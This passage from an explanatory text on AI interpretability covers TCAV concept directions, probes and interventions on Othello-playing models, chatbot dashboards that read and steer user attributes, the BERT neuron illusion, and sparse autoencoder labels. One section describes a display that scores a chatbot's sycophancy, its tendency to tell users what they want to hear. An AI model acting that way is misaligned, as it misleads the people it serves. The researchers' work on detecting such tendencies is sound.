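| A | (0.5, 0.4) | 0.30 + 0.32 = 0.62 | Yes |
| B | (1.0, −0.5) | 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20 | Yes |
| C | (−0.2, 0.3) | −0.12 + 0.24 = 0.12 | Yes |
| D | (0.1, −0.6) | 0.06 − 0.48 = −0.42 | No |

The TCAV score is 3/4, or 0.75. For photograph A, a step of 0.1 along v adds 0.06 to the first activation and 0.08 to the second, and the "cancerous" score rises by about 0.062.

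The TCAV score uses only the sign of S(x), not its size. Photograph C therefore counts as much as A, and a network whose output score rises by a negligible amount for every photograph gets a TCAV score of 1.0. Kim and colleagues mention that one could use the magnitudes instead. Near the network's output, the remaining layers may only multiply activations by weights and add them up. The gradient is then the same for every photograph, so S(x) is positive for all of them or for none, and a single run can give only 0 or 1.

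### Guarding against meaningless directions

Two sets of random photographs would also produce a boundary and an arrow, but the arrow would mean nothing. Kim and colleagues therefore train the classifier many times, typically 500, against a different random set each time. They use a t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5, the value expected if the concept had no consistent effect. They also halve the significance threshold, a Bonferroni correction for making two tests.

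Suppose five runs for "ruler" give scores of 0.65, 0.70, 0.75, 0.80 and 0.85. Their average is 0.75, about seven standard errors above 0.5, so the concept passes. Five runs for a meaningless concept might give 0.1, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, which average 0.52. That is only 0.15 standard errors above 0.5, so the concept fails.

At one layer of GoogLeNet, "dotted" had a high score for zebras, but the test removed this misleading result because the scores were not stable enough. In the layers that passed, "striped" was always the most important of the textures tested.

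Passing the test is weak evidence that a concept is important, because 500 runs make even small departures from 0.5 significant. If the runs vary with a standard deviation of 0.3, an average of 0.54 lies about three standard errors above 0.5. The test also doesn't check the concept photographs, which stay the same in every run, and a direction can depend heavily on the dataset used to find it. If all the engineer's ruler photographs also show dark marks, her arrow will point partly towards dark marks in every run.

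The team checked the directions visually in two ways. First, they sorted new pictures by how closely their activations matched a direction. When they sorted pictures of stripes by a direction for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes. Second, they generated synthetic images for directions such as "knitted" and "corgi", using code that Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert had developed for feature visualization. Both checks can expose a badly chosen direction, but a person has to judge whether the pictures look right.

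### What TCAV found in image classifiers

Kim and colleagues tested GoogLeNet and a later network, Inception V3, with concepts that were not among the networks' classes. Some results were unsurprising, such as the importance of red for fire engines and of Siberian huskies for dogsleds. Others exposed associations that few developers would want. The concept "female" was highly relevant to "apron", and race concepts affected "ping-pong ball". Using only 30 pictures per concept from an image search, they found that arms mattered more for "dumbbell" than the other concepts did. Mordvintsev and others had noticed earlier that synthetic images of dumbbells included an arm, and TCAV quantified the association.

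In a more demanding experiment, Kim and colleagues planted a shortcut in the training data. They wrote captions on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and trained four networks. In one training set the caption always matched the picture, and in the others random words replaced some or all of the captions. The networks could learn to recognize the object, read the caption or do both. They then tested each network on pictures without captions. If accuracy stayed high, the network had relied on the picture.

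Every network still classified cabs accurately without captions, and TCAV gave the picture concept a high score. For cucumbers, the networks relied more on the picture as the captions became less reliable, and the picture concept's TCAV score rose too. This agreement is good evidence that TCAV can detect a shortcut, although the experiment covered only three classes and the researchers call the accuracy test an approximation of the truth.

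The same networks provided a test of saliency maps. Fifty crowd workers each saw pictures with their maps and rated how important the image and the caption were to the network. The maps conveyed the more important of the two only 52 percent of the time, against 50 percent for guessing. Workers were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. The two types of map never both conveyed the right answer.

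This is strong evidence against relying on those maps to find such a shortcut. It doesn't show that people would do better with TCAV, because the workers saw only saliency maps, and Kim and colleagues themselves compared the TCAV scores with the accuracy figures. A fair comparison would have given some workers the TCAV scores and asked them the same questions.

The team also examined a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4. At level 4, TCAV gave high scores to the signs that doctors use and a low score to an irrelevant one. At level 1, it gave a relatively high score to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a more severe grade, which is consistent with the network's tendency to grade mild cases as moderate. The doctor who advised the team, a single expert, said she would like to tell the model to give that sign less weight at level 1. TCAV lets her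 describe the fault in medical terms but does not let her correct it.

### Reading out, sensitivity and use

Finding a ruler direction is not enough for the engineer to conclude that the network uses rulers to diagnose cancer, because that conclusion combines three claims that need different evidence.

An accurate probe, such as a linear classifier that distinguishes ruler photographs from others, shows that a concept can be read from a model's activations. It does not show that the model uses the concept. The information may be there only because the photograph contained it and the layers happened to preserve it.

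A model's output can also be sensitive to a concept's direction. TCAV measures this sensitivity by calculating how a tiny step along the direction would change the output. But a network can be sensitive to a change that never occurs. Suppose one unit has a weight of 5 in the "cancerous" score but an activation of zero for every real photograph. A step in that unit's direction would raise the score by five times the step's size, although the unit has never affected a diagnosis.

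The strongest claim is that the network uses the concept, so that its output for this photograph depends on the ruler information in its activations. Sensitivity can miss such use as well as exaggerate it. Let r be the strength of the ruler signal, and suppose that it adds

2 × max(0, r) − 2 × max(0, r − 1)

to the "cancerous" score. With r = 1.5, the signal adds 3 − 1 = 2 points. A tiny step changes nothing, because the two terms cancel, so S(x) is zero and the photograph would not count towards the TCAV score. Yet setting r to zero removes both points. To find this out, the engineer has to make a large change to the activations and see what happens, which is an intervention.

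### A network that learned Othello

A board game makes interventions easier to judge, because its rules determine the correct answer after every change. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) used Othello. Its co-authors included Viégas, Wattenberg and David Bau, who had led the work on Network Dissection. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour.

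The researchers trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves such as "E3". They gave it no rules or board, only the task of predicting a legal next move. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal in only 0.01 percent of cases, against 93.29 percent for the untrained network. To find out whether it had memorized games, the researchers trained another copy, leaving out every game that began with a particular one of the four possible openings. That copy's error rate on the full set of test games was 0.02 percent.

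To test whether the network represents the board, which it has never seen, the team trained probes to read the state of each square (black, white or empty) from the activations after each layer. Always answering "empty" would be wrong about 47 percent of the time. Linear probes were wrong at least 20.4 percent of the time, not much better than the 26.7 percent on a network with random weights. Probes with one extra layer were wrong only 1.7 percent of the time at the network's best layer.

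Probes can beat guessing even on the random network, which has learned nothing, because its activations contain enough information about the moves. A successful probe therefore proves little about what a network does. Comparing the random and trained networks also addresses a common objection to more powerful probes, that a probe might compute the answer itself. The two-layer probes had error rates of 25 to 26 percent on the random network, so most of their success on the trained network must come from training.

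To test for use, Li and colleagues changed the activations so that the probe would report a board with one square altered. They kept the probe's weights fixed and adjusted the activations x in small steps:

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

Here L measures how far the probe's output is from the altered board, and α sets the size of each step. Feature visualization adjusts pixels in a similar way. Changing a single layer didn't work well, because later layers still had access to the original moves and partly restored the old board. Changing five successive layers worked best.

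If the network uses its representation of the board, its predictions should now be legal on the altered board. The team tested this in 1,000 cases. When the altered board had N legal moves, they took the network's top N predictions and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves missed. The average was 0.12 errors per case, compared with 2.68 when the team left the activations unchanged. Every illegal move in the top N pushes out a legal one, so errors come in pairs, and an average of 0.12 means that at least 94 percent of the cases had no errors.

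In another 1,000 cases, the altered boards could never arise in legal play, so the network could not have learned what to do on them by memorizing games that contained them. The average error was 0.06, compared with 2.59 without the change. This result is much stronger evidence that the network uses the information than the probe's accuracy is, and it concerns the property the researchers had tried to change.

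The team also used the intervention to explain the network's predictions. For a predicted move, they altered the representation of each square in turn and recorded how far the probability of the move fell. They then coloured the board by these numbers to make what they call a latent saliency map. For the network trained on random games, the map highlighted the squares that made the move legal. For another network trained on championship games, it also highlighted many other squares, as one would expect when players choose moves for strategic reasons. Li and colleagues describe the method as a generalization of TCAV that makes a large change to the activations instead of a tiny one.

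These maps come closer than ordinary saliency maps to giving a player a useful reason, because they refer to discs on a board. They can mislead when a move traps discs along two lines. Changing just one line leaves the move legal and has little effect on the prediction, so the map may show neither line as essential. The researchers think an experienced player could guess from the maps what the network's training had aimed at, but they did not test this with players.

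### Black and white, or mine and yours

Because their linear probes performed poorly, Li and colleagues concluded that the network's representation of the board was nonlinear "in an essential way". Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes work very well when the labels are "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player whose turn it is, instead of black and white.

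| Probe | Labels for each square | Accuracy at the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Two-layer | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

The choice of labels can determine whether a linear probe works. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let p be 1 if black is to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black when m and p are equal, and white when they differ. Suppose a linear probe computes am + bp + c and answers "black" when the result is above zero. The results for the two black cases, a + b + c and −a − b + c, add up to 2c, so c must be positive. The results for the two white cases also add up to 2c, so c cannot be positive. A linear probe therefore cannot classify all four cases correctly, but a probe with an extra layer can.

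The calculation also suggests that the linear probes for colour had found only which squares were occupied. This is easy to track, because a square stays occupied once someone has played there. A probe that identified the occupied squares but guessed their colours would be wrong on about half of the 47 percent of squares that hold a disc, or 23.5 percent of all squares. The linear probes in both studies had error rates close to this.

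"Black disc" is an obvious concept to a person watching the game, but a researcher who searched only for that direction would have concluded that the network had no simple representation of the board. Nanda and colleagues call this "the danger of *projecting our preconceptions*". A failed search with TCAV could likewise mean that the researcher tested the wrong concept.

The new directions also made the intervention simpler. To turn an opponent's disc into the player's own, Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the "mine" direction to the activations at each layer:

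x′ = x + αv

This single addition gave an average error of 0.10, as good as the earlier method's 0.12. Adding the "empty" direction could also erase a disc, with an error of 0.02, compared with 0.11 for the earlier method and 2.73 without any change.

Once a probe has found a linear direction for a human concept, researchers can also use it to trace the model's computation. Each component of a transformer adds its output to a running total, so researchers can measure how much each one contributes to that direction. Nanda and colleagues found that attention heads in the first layer pass on information about which squares players have used. A probe for "empty" was 76.8 percent accurate before those heads and 98.9 percent accurate after them. The researchers also found heads that attend only to the current player's moves and others that attend only to the opponent's, which fits the "mine" and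 "yours" representation.

The board representation doesn't explain everything the network does. If the network always worked out the board before the legal moves, the correct board should appear in an earlier layer than the correct moves. From about move 30, the correct moves often appeared first. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler rules may suffice late in the game, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves. Interventions on the board still worked in late positions, with an average error of 0.112 against 1.988 without them, so the network seems to use the board alongside some other method.

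Later studies extended the Othello work. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports almost identical accuracies for "mine" and "yours", and finds that a linear probe works even on a network with one layer. The board may therefore be easier to compute than the eight layers of Othello-GPT suggest. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) tests the hypothesis on several other language models with new probing methods.

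### A dashboard for a chatbot

Researchers can also apply the tools used on Othello models to chatbots, where the concept they look for can be the user, although conversation has no rules against which to check every answer. Weaver (2025), in *Inside the Black Box*, traces the idea of studying how a chatbot represents its user to 2023, when Viégas, a native Portuguese speaker, asked ChatGPT in Portuguese what to wear to a formal work event. It recommended a suit and used masculine grammatical forms. When she suggested a dress, it agreed and switched to feminine forms. She and Wattenberg wondered whether the model had an internal representation of gender, and what else about a user it might represent.

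Their laboratory at Harvard built a prototype called TalkTuner on LLaMA, Meta's openly available language model. Linear probes estimate the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the model's activations. A panel beside the conversation shows these estimates with a level of confidence and updates them as the user writes. The age categories are child, adolescent, adult and older adult, and even "Hi, how are you?" can change which one the panel shows.

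The panel also has controls, so a 25-year-old user can change the setting if it shows "older adult". The program then shifts the activations towards the chosen category, as Nanda and colleagues did with the "mine" direction, and the chatbot's next answers may differ. Wattenberg says the system can give opposite answers depending only on whom it is talking to.

The panel's readings and its controls provide different evidence. A reading of "80 percent adult" is the probe's confidence, and the model's answers might not depend on the representation the probe reads. When a user changes the setting, asks the same question again and gets a different answer, she has intervened and learned that the answer can depend on that representation. Asking several times in each setting is useful because a chatbot's wording can vary even when nothing else has changed.

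Viégas and Wattenberg's team tested the prototype with 19 students. Participants valued seeing the internal readings, used them to find biased behaviour and felt more in control. Seven said that the panel made the chatbot more transparent. Some felt that the system understood them, and others felt watched. One preferred a user model that people can see and correct over a hidden one. Weaver reports that the readings became more accurate as the bot dealt with more users. A trained model doesn't learn from one user to the next, so the readings more likely improved because users revealed more as they talked.

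A study with nineteen students can show that people find such a panel interesting and can use it, but the group was too small and too uniform to show how the wider public would react. Most of the reported benefits are feelings, and feelings of transparency are weak evidence in this area. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026) cites earlier research in which even explanations that misrepresented a model increased people's trust in it.

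### Probes that learn stereotypes

A more basic problem is that the probes may have learned to detect stereotypes instead of users' attributes. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) points out that a language model wrote the user messages used to train the dashboard's probes, and that it often conveyed these attributes through stereotypes. If most of the "women" in the data ask about dresses, a probe can learn to detect dresses. It would then report "female" for a man buying a dress as a present, and nobody could tell from the panel whether the chatbot's answers depended on gender or on the topic. Participants in a 2025 workshop at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, where Viégas and Wattenberg presented the prototype, raised a similar concern. According to Weaver, they proposed training and testing such probes on real conversations.

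*Reading Between the Prompts* instead trains its probes on short introductions, written to a fixed template, that either state the user's demographic group or give no information about it. When stereotypes elsewhere in a conversation conflicted with what the user had said, shifting the activations towards the stated group was highly effective in all the models tested. If the user had not mentioned a group, the researchers shifted the activations towards the "no information" category. This adds a useful option to the dashboard, since a user may not want the chatbot to assume anything about her.

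*Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) addresses the difference between reading a concept from a model's activations and showing that the model uses it. It examines messages that combine cues such as a mention of Kwanzaa, the slang phrase "no cap" or a question about playground games. The researchers found an internal signal whose size tracks how far such cues shift the model's recommendations. Suppressing the signal at selected layers reduced the shift at least as well as instructing the model to ignore demographics, and left its general reasoning largely intact. The instruction occasionally increased stereotyping. An interface that acts on the activations may therefore be more reliable than one that only lets users type "don't make assumptions about me."

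### From feeling informed to predicting behaviour

TalkTuner displays a model's internal representation of the user. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab have used similar methods to display tendencies of the chatbot itself. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), people designed a chatbot by writing its instructions, and some of them saw a chart of the traits that those instructions would activate. The chart did not significantly change how much people used the chatbot (8.2 messages on average, against 9.1 in the control group) or how often they revised its instructions (1.64 versions on average, against 1.58).

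Karny and colleagues tested a version that updates throughout a conversation. It shows six traits, including empathy, toxicity and sycophancy, which is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. To find the direction for sycophancy, the researchers averaged the activations for sycophantic answers and subtracted the average for honest ones. The score for a new message is

s = (a · v) / ‖v‖²

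where a is the list of activations at the end of the user's message, v is the trait's direction and ‖v‖ is its length. If v were (3, 4) and a were (6, 3), for example, the score would be 30 / 25 = 1.2. The interface can show it before the chatbot begins to reply.

The experiment had 246 participants, far more than the dashboard study, and randomly assigned them to a control condition, a fixed chart or the updating chart. They predicted a chatbot's behaviour from its instructions and then judged its behaviour after talking to it. The displays improved these judgements by 0.36 standard deviations. If the results follow a bell curve, the average person with a display did better than about 64 percent of people without one. The updating chart did better than the fixed one by 0.32 standard deviations, and the displays also reduced overconfidence. The gains are modest, but the dashboard study did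 not measure people's predictions and judgements in this way.

Karny and colleagues also tested the scores by having another language model write instructions that called for each trait at levels from 1 to 10. The scores tracked these levels closely, with an R² of at least 0.90 for every trait. Three people rated a sample of the instructions, and their ratings differed from the intended levels by about one point on average. But the test compares the scores only with the instructions, and the scores come from activations that exist before the chatbot replies. A high toxicity score might therefore reflect an instruction to be toxic, which the chatbot could still refuse. Comparing the scores with ratings of the replies, especially in long conversations without such instructions, would better test a display meant to warn of gradual changes.

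A similar direction can also be used to adjust a chatbot to a user's ordinary preferences. *Steerable Chatbots* (2025) compared four chatbot interfaces in a user study, including one with a slider and one that inferred the preference from the conversation. The preferences concerned cost, ambience, cuisine and age group. Participants reported their true preferences, which the researchers could compare with the chatbots' behaviour.

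All of these interfaces need access to a model's activations. Karny and colleagues chose Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct partly because running it on their own computers gave them this access. Users of a commercial chatbot with secret weights could have such a display only if the company built it. Participants in the Berkman Klein workshop proposed giving users access to the traits a system infers about them and creating incentives for companies to open their models.

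## When a neuron only seems to have a meaning

A dashboard that shows a chatbot's internal representation of its user works only if somebody has labelled the right direction in the model's activations. In 2021, seven researchers at Google, including Viégas and Wattenberg, examined the seemingly easier method of labelling a single neuron from the texts that activate it most strongly. They found that the label can change completely when the texts come from a different dataset.

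### Neuron 221

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues describe neuron 221 in BERT's last layer. They ran 164,246 Quora questions through the model and looked at the ones that activated this neuron most. These asked about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. Anyone who saw only this list would probably conclude that the neuron detects song titles, or perhaps questions of the form "What is the meaning of…?"

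The researchers then ran 58,645 sentences from Wikipedia through the same model. The strongest examples began with a date and reported an event, such as a football club's talks about a new stadium or a pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. Among 198,085 sentences from online novels, the strongest examples described people taking things out of bags and pockets, such as a document from a briefcase, a business card or a walkie-talkie. Each of the three lists has an obvious theme, but knowing one theme would not have helped anyone predict the other two.

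The skin classifier could mislead its engineer in the same way. If her clinic's photographs contain rulers, the images that most activate some channel may all show rulers. At a hospital that never uses rulers, the same channel might respond most to the seams of a hospital gown, and an engineer there would have equally good evidence for giving it a different name.

### An experiment with random directions

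To find out whether neuron 221 was unusual, Bolukbasi and colleagues added 203,736 passages from a random sample of Wikipedia, bringing the four collections to 624,712 sentences in total. BERT puts a special marker in front of every sentence, and researchers often use the activations at this marker as a summary of the sentence. In the last layer, this summary, x, has 768 numbers. Each of these numbers is a "neuron" in this study.

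The researchers also ranked sentences by random directions. A sentence's score for a direction v is x · v, a dot product like the one TCAV uses. A single neuron is the special case in which v has a 1 in one place and zeros everywhere else. For example, if a sentence has three activations, x = (0.2, −0.5, 0.8), the direction (0, 0, 1) gives the third neuron's activation, 0.8. The direction (0.6, −0.8, 0) mixes the first two neurons and gives 0.12 + 0.40 = 0.52.

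Two annotators from a group of six then read each set of ten sentences and noted any property that several of the sentences shared. The annotators knew which collection the sentences came from, but not whether the set contained the strongest examples or random sentences.

| Ten sentences shown | Number of sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
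| Strongest for a neuron | 25 | 20 (80%) | 3 (12%) | 2 (8%) |
| Strongest for a random direction | 33 | 27 (82%) | 0 | 6 (18%) |
| Random sentences | 29 | 4 (14%) | 14 (48%) | 11 (38%) |

The patterns were also fairly strong, covering an average of 6.8 of the ten sentences for neurons, 6.9 for random directions and 5.1 for random sentences.

The comparison with random sentences shows that people weren't imagining most of the patterns. But the patterns aren't evidence that a neuron is special, because random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of neurons, produced them just as often. Network Dissection had found that random mixtures in an image network matched far fewer concepts than the network's own units, but its test was stricter because it accepted only concepts from a fixed list, whereas the annotators could name anything that ten sentences had in common.

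The researchers counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four collections. This number is less certain than the percentages in the table. Counting patterns across collections requires people to see the same neuron's sentences from several collections, and the paper does not make clear for how many neurons they did. The 25 sets divide into only five to eight per collection.

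### Why almost any direction looks meaningful

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the collections, which occupy different regions of BERT's activation space. A simple linear classifier could distinguish most of the collections using only the activations. If each collection is a separate cloud of points, the points furthest in a given direction are in a different place for each collection. Their activations may also differ in size. When the researchers compared the ten strongest activations in pairs of collections, the ranges overlapped in only 38 percent of cases.

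This explains why the theme changes, but not why there is a theme at all. The researchers attribute this to BERT giving similar sentences similar activations, which they call local semantic coherence. Sentences at the edge of a cloud are often neighbours, so they tend to share a topic or a form, whichever direction was used to find them.

They tested this by comparing two sets of similarities. One held the similarities between a direction's ten strongest sentences, and the other those between each strong sentence and its nearest neighbours in the full activation space. If the strongest sentences are simply neighbours, the two sets should look alike. The researchers sorted each set into a histogram and calculated

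L = Σ min(h₁(i), h₂(i)) / Σ max(h₁(i), h₂(i))

where h₁(i) and h₂(i) are the heights of the two histograms in bin i. For the invented histograms (2, 5, 3) and (1, 3, 6), L is (1 + 3 + 3) / (2 + 5 + 6), or 0.54. The real scores averaged 0.026 for directions in which annotators had found a meaning and 0.010 for the others.

That difference is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0004), though it was not statistically significant in two of the four collections. The researchers conclude that the patterns come primarily from local neighbourhoods. But both scores are close to zero on a scale that goes up to 1, so the test is better evidence that neighbourhoods are linked to apparent meaning than that they are its main source.

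A few unusual sentences also appear among the top ten examples for many neurons. One Quora question, about a line in a Dr. Dre song, was in the top ten for 56 different neurons. The 1 percent of Quora questions that lay furthest from the others filled 48 percent of all top-ten places. Removing the most distant 1 percent, or even 10 percent, did not eliminate the illusion.

The last cause is that some annotators find patterns very readily. One found patterns in 56 percent of the directions they examined, and another recorded 40 patterns in 25 directions.

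### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

The researchers distinguish three ways in which BERT might represent a concept such as mathematics. If the concept is global, moving in a particular direction from any starting point leads to more and more sentences about mathematics. If it is dataset-level, the direction works only in the region where one dataset's sentences lie. If it is local, sentences about mathematics lie close together, but no direction leads steadily towards more of them.

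To look for global concepts, the researchers took 915 words that were common in all four collections. They sorted each collection by a neuron's activation, split it into five equal groups and counted how often each word appeared in each group. In the Quora questions, for example, "quick" became steadily rarer as the activation of neuron 275 rose. Five counts in random order would rise or fall steadily only 1.7 percent of the time (2 of 120 orderings). Within single collections, between 23 and 30 percent of word-neuron pairs showed a steady rise or fall, but only 1.9 percent did in all four.

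Such agreement would occur by chance less than once in ten million cases. BERT therefore seems to have some global directions, but most of the regularities found in one collection do not extend to all the others. The most consistent trends involved quotation marks and common words such as "can", "is" and "are". These trends may reflect grammar and style more than subject matter.

Even where global directions exist, looking at the strongest examples is a poor way to find them. A sentence usually involves several concepts, so ten sentences that share one may share others by accident. A direction can also combine concepts. If it mixes ten of them equally, each of its ten strongest sentences might illustrate a different one, and a reader would see no pattern.

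### What the BERT result does and does not rule out

"Song titles" accurately describes the Quora questions that activate neuron 221 most, but not the neuron as a whole. For some purposes the narrower description is enough. If a clinic uses the skin classifier only on its own photographs, a label that holds for those photographs may be enough for its engineer, until the clinic buys a new camera or begins treating patients from another region. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing an interpretation on several datasets, and they extend the warning to concept directions that researchers use to measure or reduce bias.

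The experiment is about the labels people give neurons, and it does not show that neurons have no meaning. It also leaves open what BERT does with them, because the researchers never changed an activation to see how that affected the output.

The study also covers only one model, one kind of summary and a few neurons. It found patterns in 20 of 25 sets for neurons, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60 to 93 percent. The team looked only informally at two earlier layers, where they believe the illusion also occurs. The word "neuron" also calls for caution, because the 768 numbers are the running total to which each part of BERT adds its output. Unlike the neurons in the middle of a layer, they do not each pass through a function such as max(0, x). Nothing in BERT's design favours single positions in this total over mixtures of them, so it is less surprising that random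 directions did as well as neurons. Neurons with their own activation function might behave differently.

Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, argue that some such neurons may escape the problem. They study what they call next-token neurons, whose output weights point strongly towards one word. For each neuron they calculate

s = max over all words t of (w · eₜ)

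where w is the neuron's list of output weights and eₜ is the list of numbers that represents word t. A neuron with a high score for "go" pushes the model towards predicting "go" whenever it is active, whatever text caused the activation. Its label comes from the weights, so a change of text collection cannot alter it.

Their other argument is that they drew their examples from the Pile, a large mixture of code, books, academic writing and other texts. Every set of examples came from at least two of the Pile's parts, most often four. This is a weaker safeguard, because if someone pooled all the collections and took the ten strongest sentences for neuron 221, the list might contain only songs or only dates, depending on which reached the highest activations, and leave out the other themes. Neo and colleagues acknowledge that a neuron might reach its highest activations in only one kind of text,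 and that they did not study weaker activations. Their method also leaves open why the neuron becomes active. For the word "as", they found an attention head that activates the neuron in phrases like "as early as" but not in "such as".

### More features than neurons

Researchers who study circuits had found a related problem in GoogLeNet's polysemantic units, such as one that responds to both cats and cars. These units make a diagram of connections ambiguous, because a strong weight from that unit could relate to either cats or cars. The researchers' main explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Nelson Elhage and colleagues including Wattenberg, showed how this can happen in simple models.

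Suppose a network has two units and needs three features. It can assign them these directions:

| Feature | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Songs | 0.87 | 0.5 |
| Dates | −0.87 | 0.5 |
| Recipes | 0 | −1 |

A text about a song produces the activations (0.87, 0.5). To recover the features, a later layer multiplies these activations by the corresponding numbers in each feature's direction and adds the products. The result is 1 for songs and −0.5 for both dates and recipes. Applying max(0, x) turns the negative values into 0, leaving only "songs". If a text contains both a song and a date, the activations are (0, 1), and the results are 0.5 for songs, 0.5 for dates and 0 for recipes. If it contains all three, the activations cancel to (0, 0), and the layer can't recover any of the features. The scheme therefore works well only when few features are active at once.

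Unit 2 has the same activation, 0.5, for songs and for dates. Its strongest examples would all be about songs in a collection of music questions, and all about dates in an encyclopedia. Superposition could therefore produce the behaviour of neuron 221. Bolukbasi and colleagues give a different explanation, and their experiment can't distinguish between the two, because a neuron with three real meanings and a neuron that happens to point towards three different neighbourhoods would both produce lists like these.

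### Sparse autoencoders

If superposition is right, researchers should stop labelling units and look for the directions. A sparse autoencoder searches for them automatically. This auxiliary network turns a list of activations x into a much longer list of features f, and then turns the features back into activations:

f = max(0, Wₑx + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

Here x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of x, and the W's and b's are learned weights and constants. Each column of W_d is the direction of one feature. According to *ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025), a typical autoencoder for one layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B model turns 2,304 activations into 16,384 features. Usually fewer than 1 percent of the features are active for any one input.

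Without further pressure, an autoencoder with so much room could copy the activations in countless ways. Its training therefore minimizes a sum of two terms. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, describe the version from Anthropic, which adds a penalty on the size of the features to the squared error:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term is large when the reconstruction is poor. The second grows with the total activity of the features, and λ sets how much it counts. Take the song text with x = (0.87, 0.5) and λ = 0.1. An autoencoder that has learned the "songs" direction can reconstruct x with one feature at strength 1, which gives a loss of 0 + 0.1 = 0.1. An autoencoder whose features simply copy the two units needs strengths of 0.87 and 0.5, and its loss is 0.137. The penalty favours the single feature. (Its designers must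 also limit the length of the directions, or the autoencoder could evade the penalty by making the features tiny and the directions enormous.)

The penalty makes the autoencoder systematically understate features. In the same example, lowering the feature's strength from 1 to 0.95 adds an error of 0.0025 but reduces the penalty by 0.005. The autoencoder would drop a feature with a true strength below 0.05 altogether. Some versions avoid this by fixing the number of active features instead of using a penalty.

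### Coffee, coffins and plural nouns

An autoencoder's features come without labels, and there are far too many for people to label by hand. Ronge and colleagues report that Anthropic's largest autoencoder for its Claude 3 Sonnet model had about 34 million. A language model therefore reads passages that activate a feature and writes a label for it. A language model then uses the label to predict the feature's activation on other passages, and the label's score reflects how well those predictions match the actual activations. Labelling a feature still starts from its strongest examples, as it did with neuron 221.

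Ronge and colleagues tested features from 32 autoencoders, one for each layer of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, using automatic labels from Neuronpedia, a website for browsing such features. They first confirmed that the method can work well. A feature in layer 18 labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms" responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese. When they increased its activation, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita.

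Other labels were wrong. A feature in layer 29 labeled "references to coffee" responded to the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". Given a sentence about people lowering something at a funeral, the unchanged model wrote about a coffin, but with the feature suppressed it used words such as "casket". The examples alone could not settle whether the feature tracked the letters, but this test did, because suppressing the idea of coffee would not have removed the word "coffin". A "Morocco" feature similarly responded to "morsel" and "morals". In the most extreme case, a feature with a label about climate change was active on more than 96 percent of all word fragments.

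Five features in layer 18 had labels related to coffee. For each feature, Ronge and colleagues chose ten words that fitted its label especially well and measured how all five features responded. If the labels were precise, each feature should have been strongest on its own words. That happened for two of the five, compared with one expected by chance. They conclude that the labels can't be used to tell these features apart.

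The researchers say that they selected these examples, which don't show how often such labels fail. They also didn't compare the strongest examples of one feature across several collections, which would be the direct counterpart of the BERT experiment. Their cases show the same kind of mistake, in which a label fits the examples it came from but fails on other text. The choice of text may also matter before anyone labels a feature, because an autoencoder learns its features from a particular collection. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a theoretical work from 2026, describes a loop in which the choice of data biases the features, people over-interpret the labels, and the resulting claims influence the next choice of data.

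*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) cites a finding similar to the one about random directions in BERT. Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing, and got automatic scores similar to those for trained models. A high score therefore does not show that a feature reflects something the model learned, and a probe's success did not show this in the Othello experiments either.

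McCann is concerned that many features can share one accurate label. He examined 722 features that researchers had labelled by hand in two small language models and found only 235 different labels. About 82 percent of the features shared a label with at least one other, and "plural nouns" covered 101 features in 18 layers. Identifying one feature out of 722 takes log₂ 722, or about 9.5 bits. A label supplied 6.65 bits on average, which leaves about as much uncertainty as a choice among seven equally likely features.

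This sample probably exaggerates the problem, because its most common labels almost all concern singular and plural and so cover a narrow range of features. Features in different layers may also deserve the same short label. Still, the labels left out real differences. The original researchers' notes show that some of the "plural nouns" features responded mainly in algebra or in scientific texts. McCann proposes testing a label on pairs of similar features by having a judge tell a passage that activates only one of them from a passage that activates only the other. He has not yet tried this on automatic labels.

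*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a labelling procedure that includes a version of this test. The language model that writes the label receives up to ten of the strongest examples and five more from each quarter of the activation range, so the label is based on weaker responses too. A different model tests the label on separate articles, including passages where a similar feature is active and this one is not. The procedure would probably expose the climate change feature. It would be less likely to catch a label that holds for articles but fails for novels or computer code.

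### Checking a label by hand

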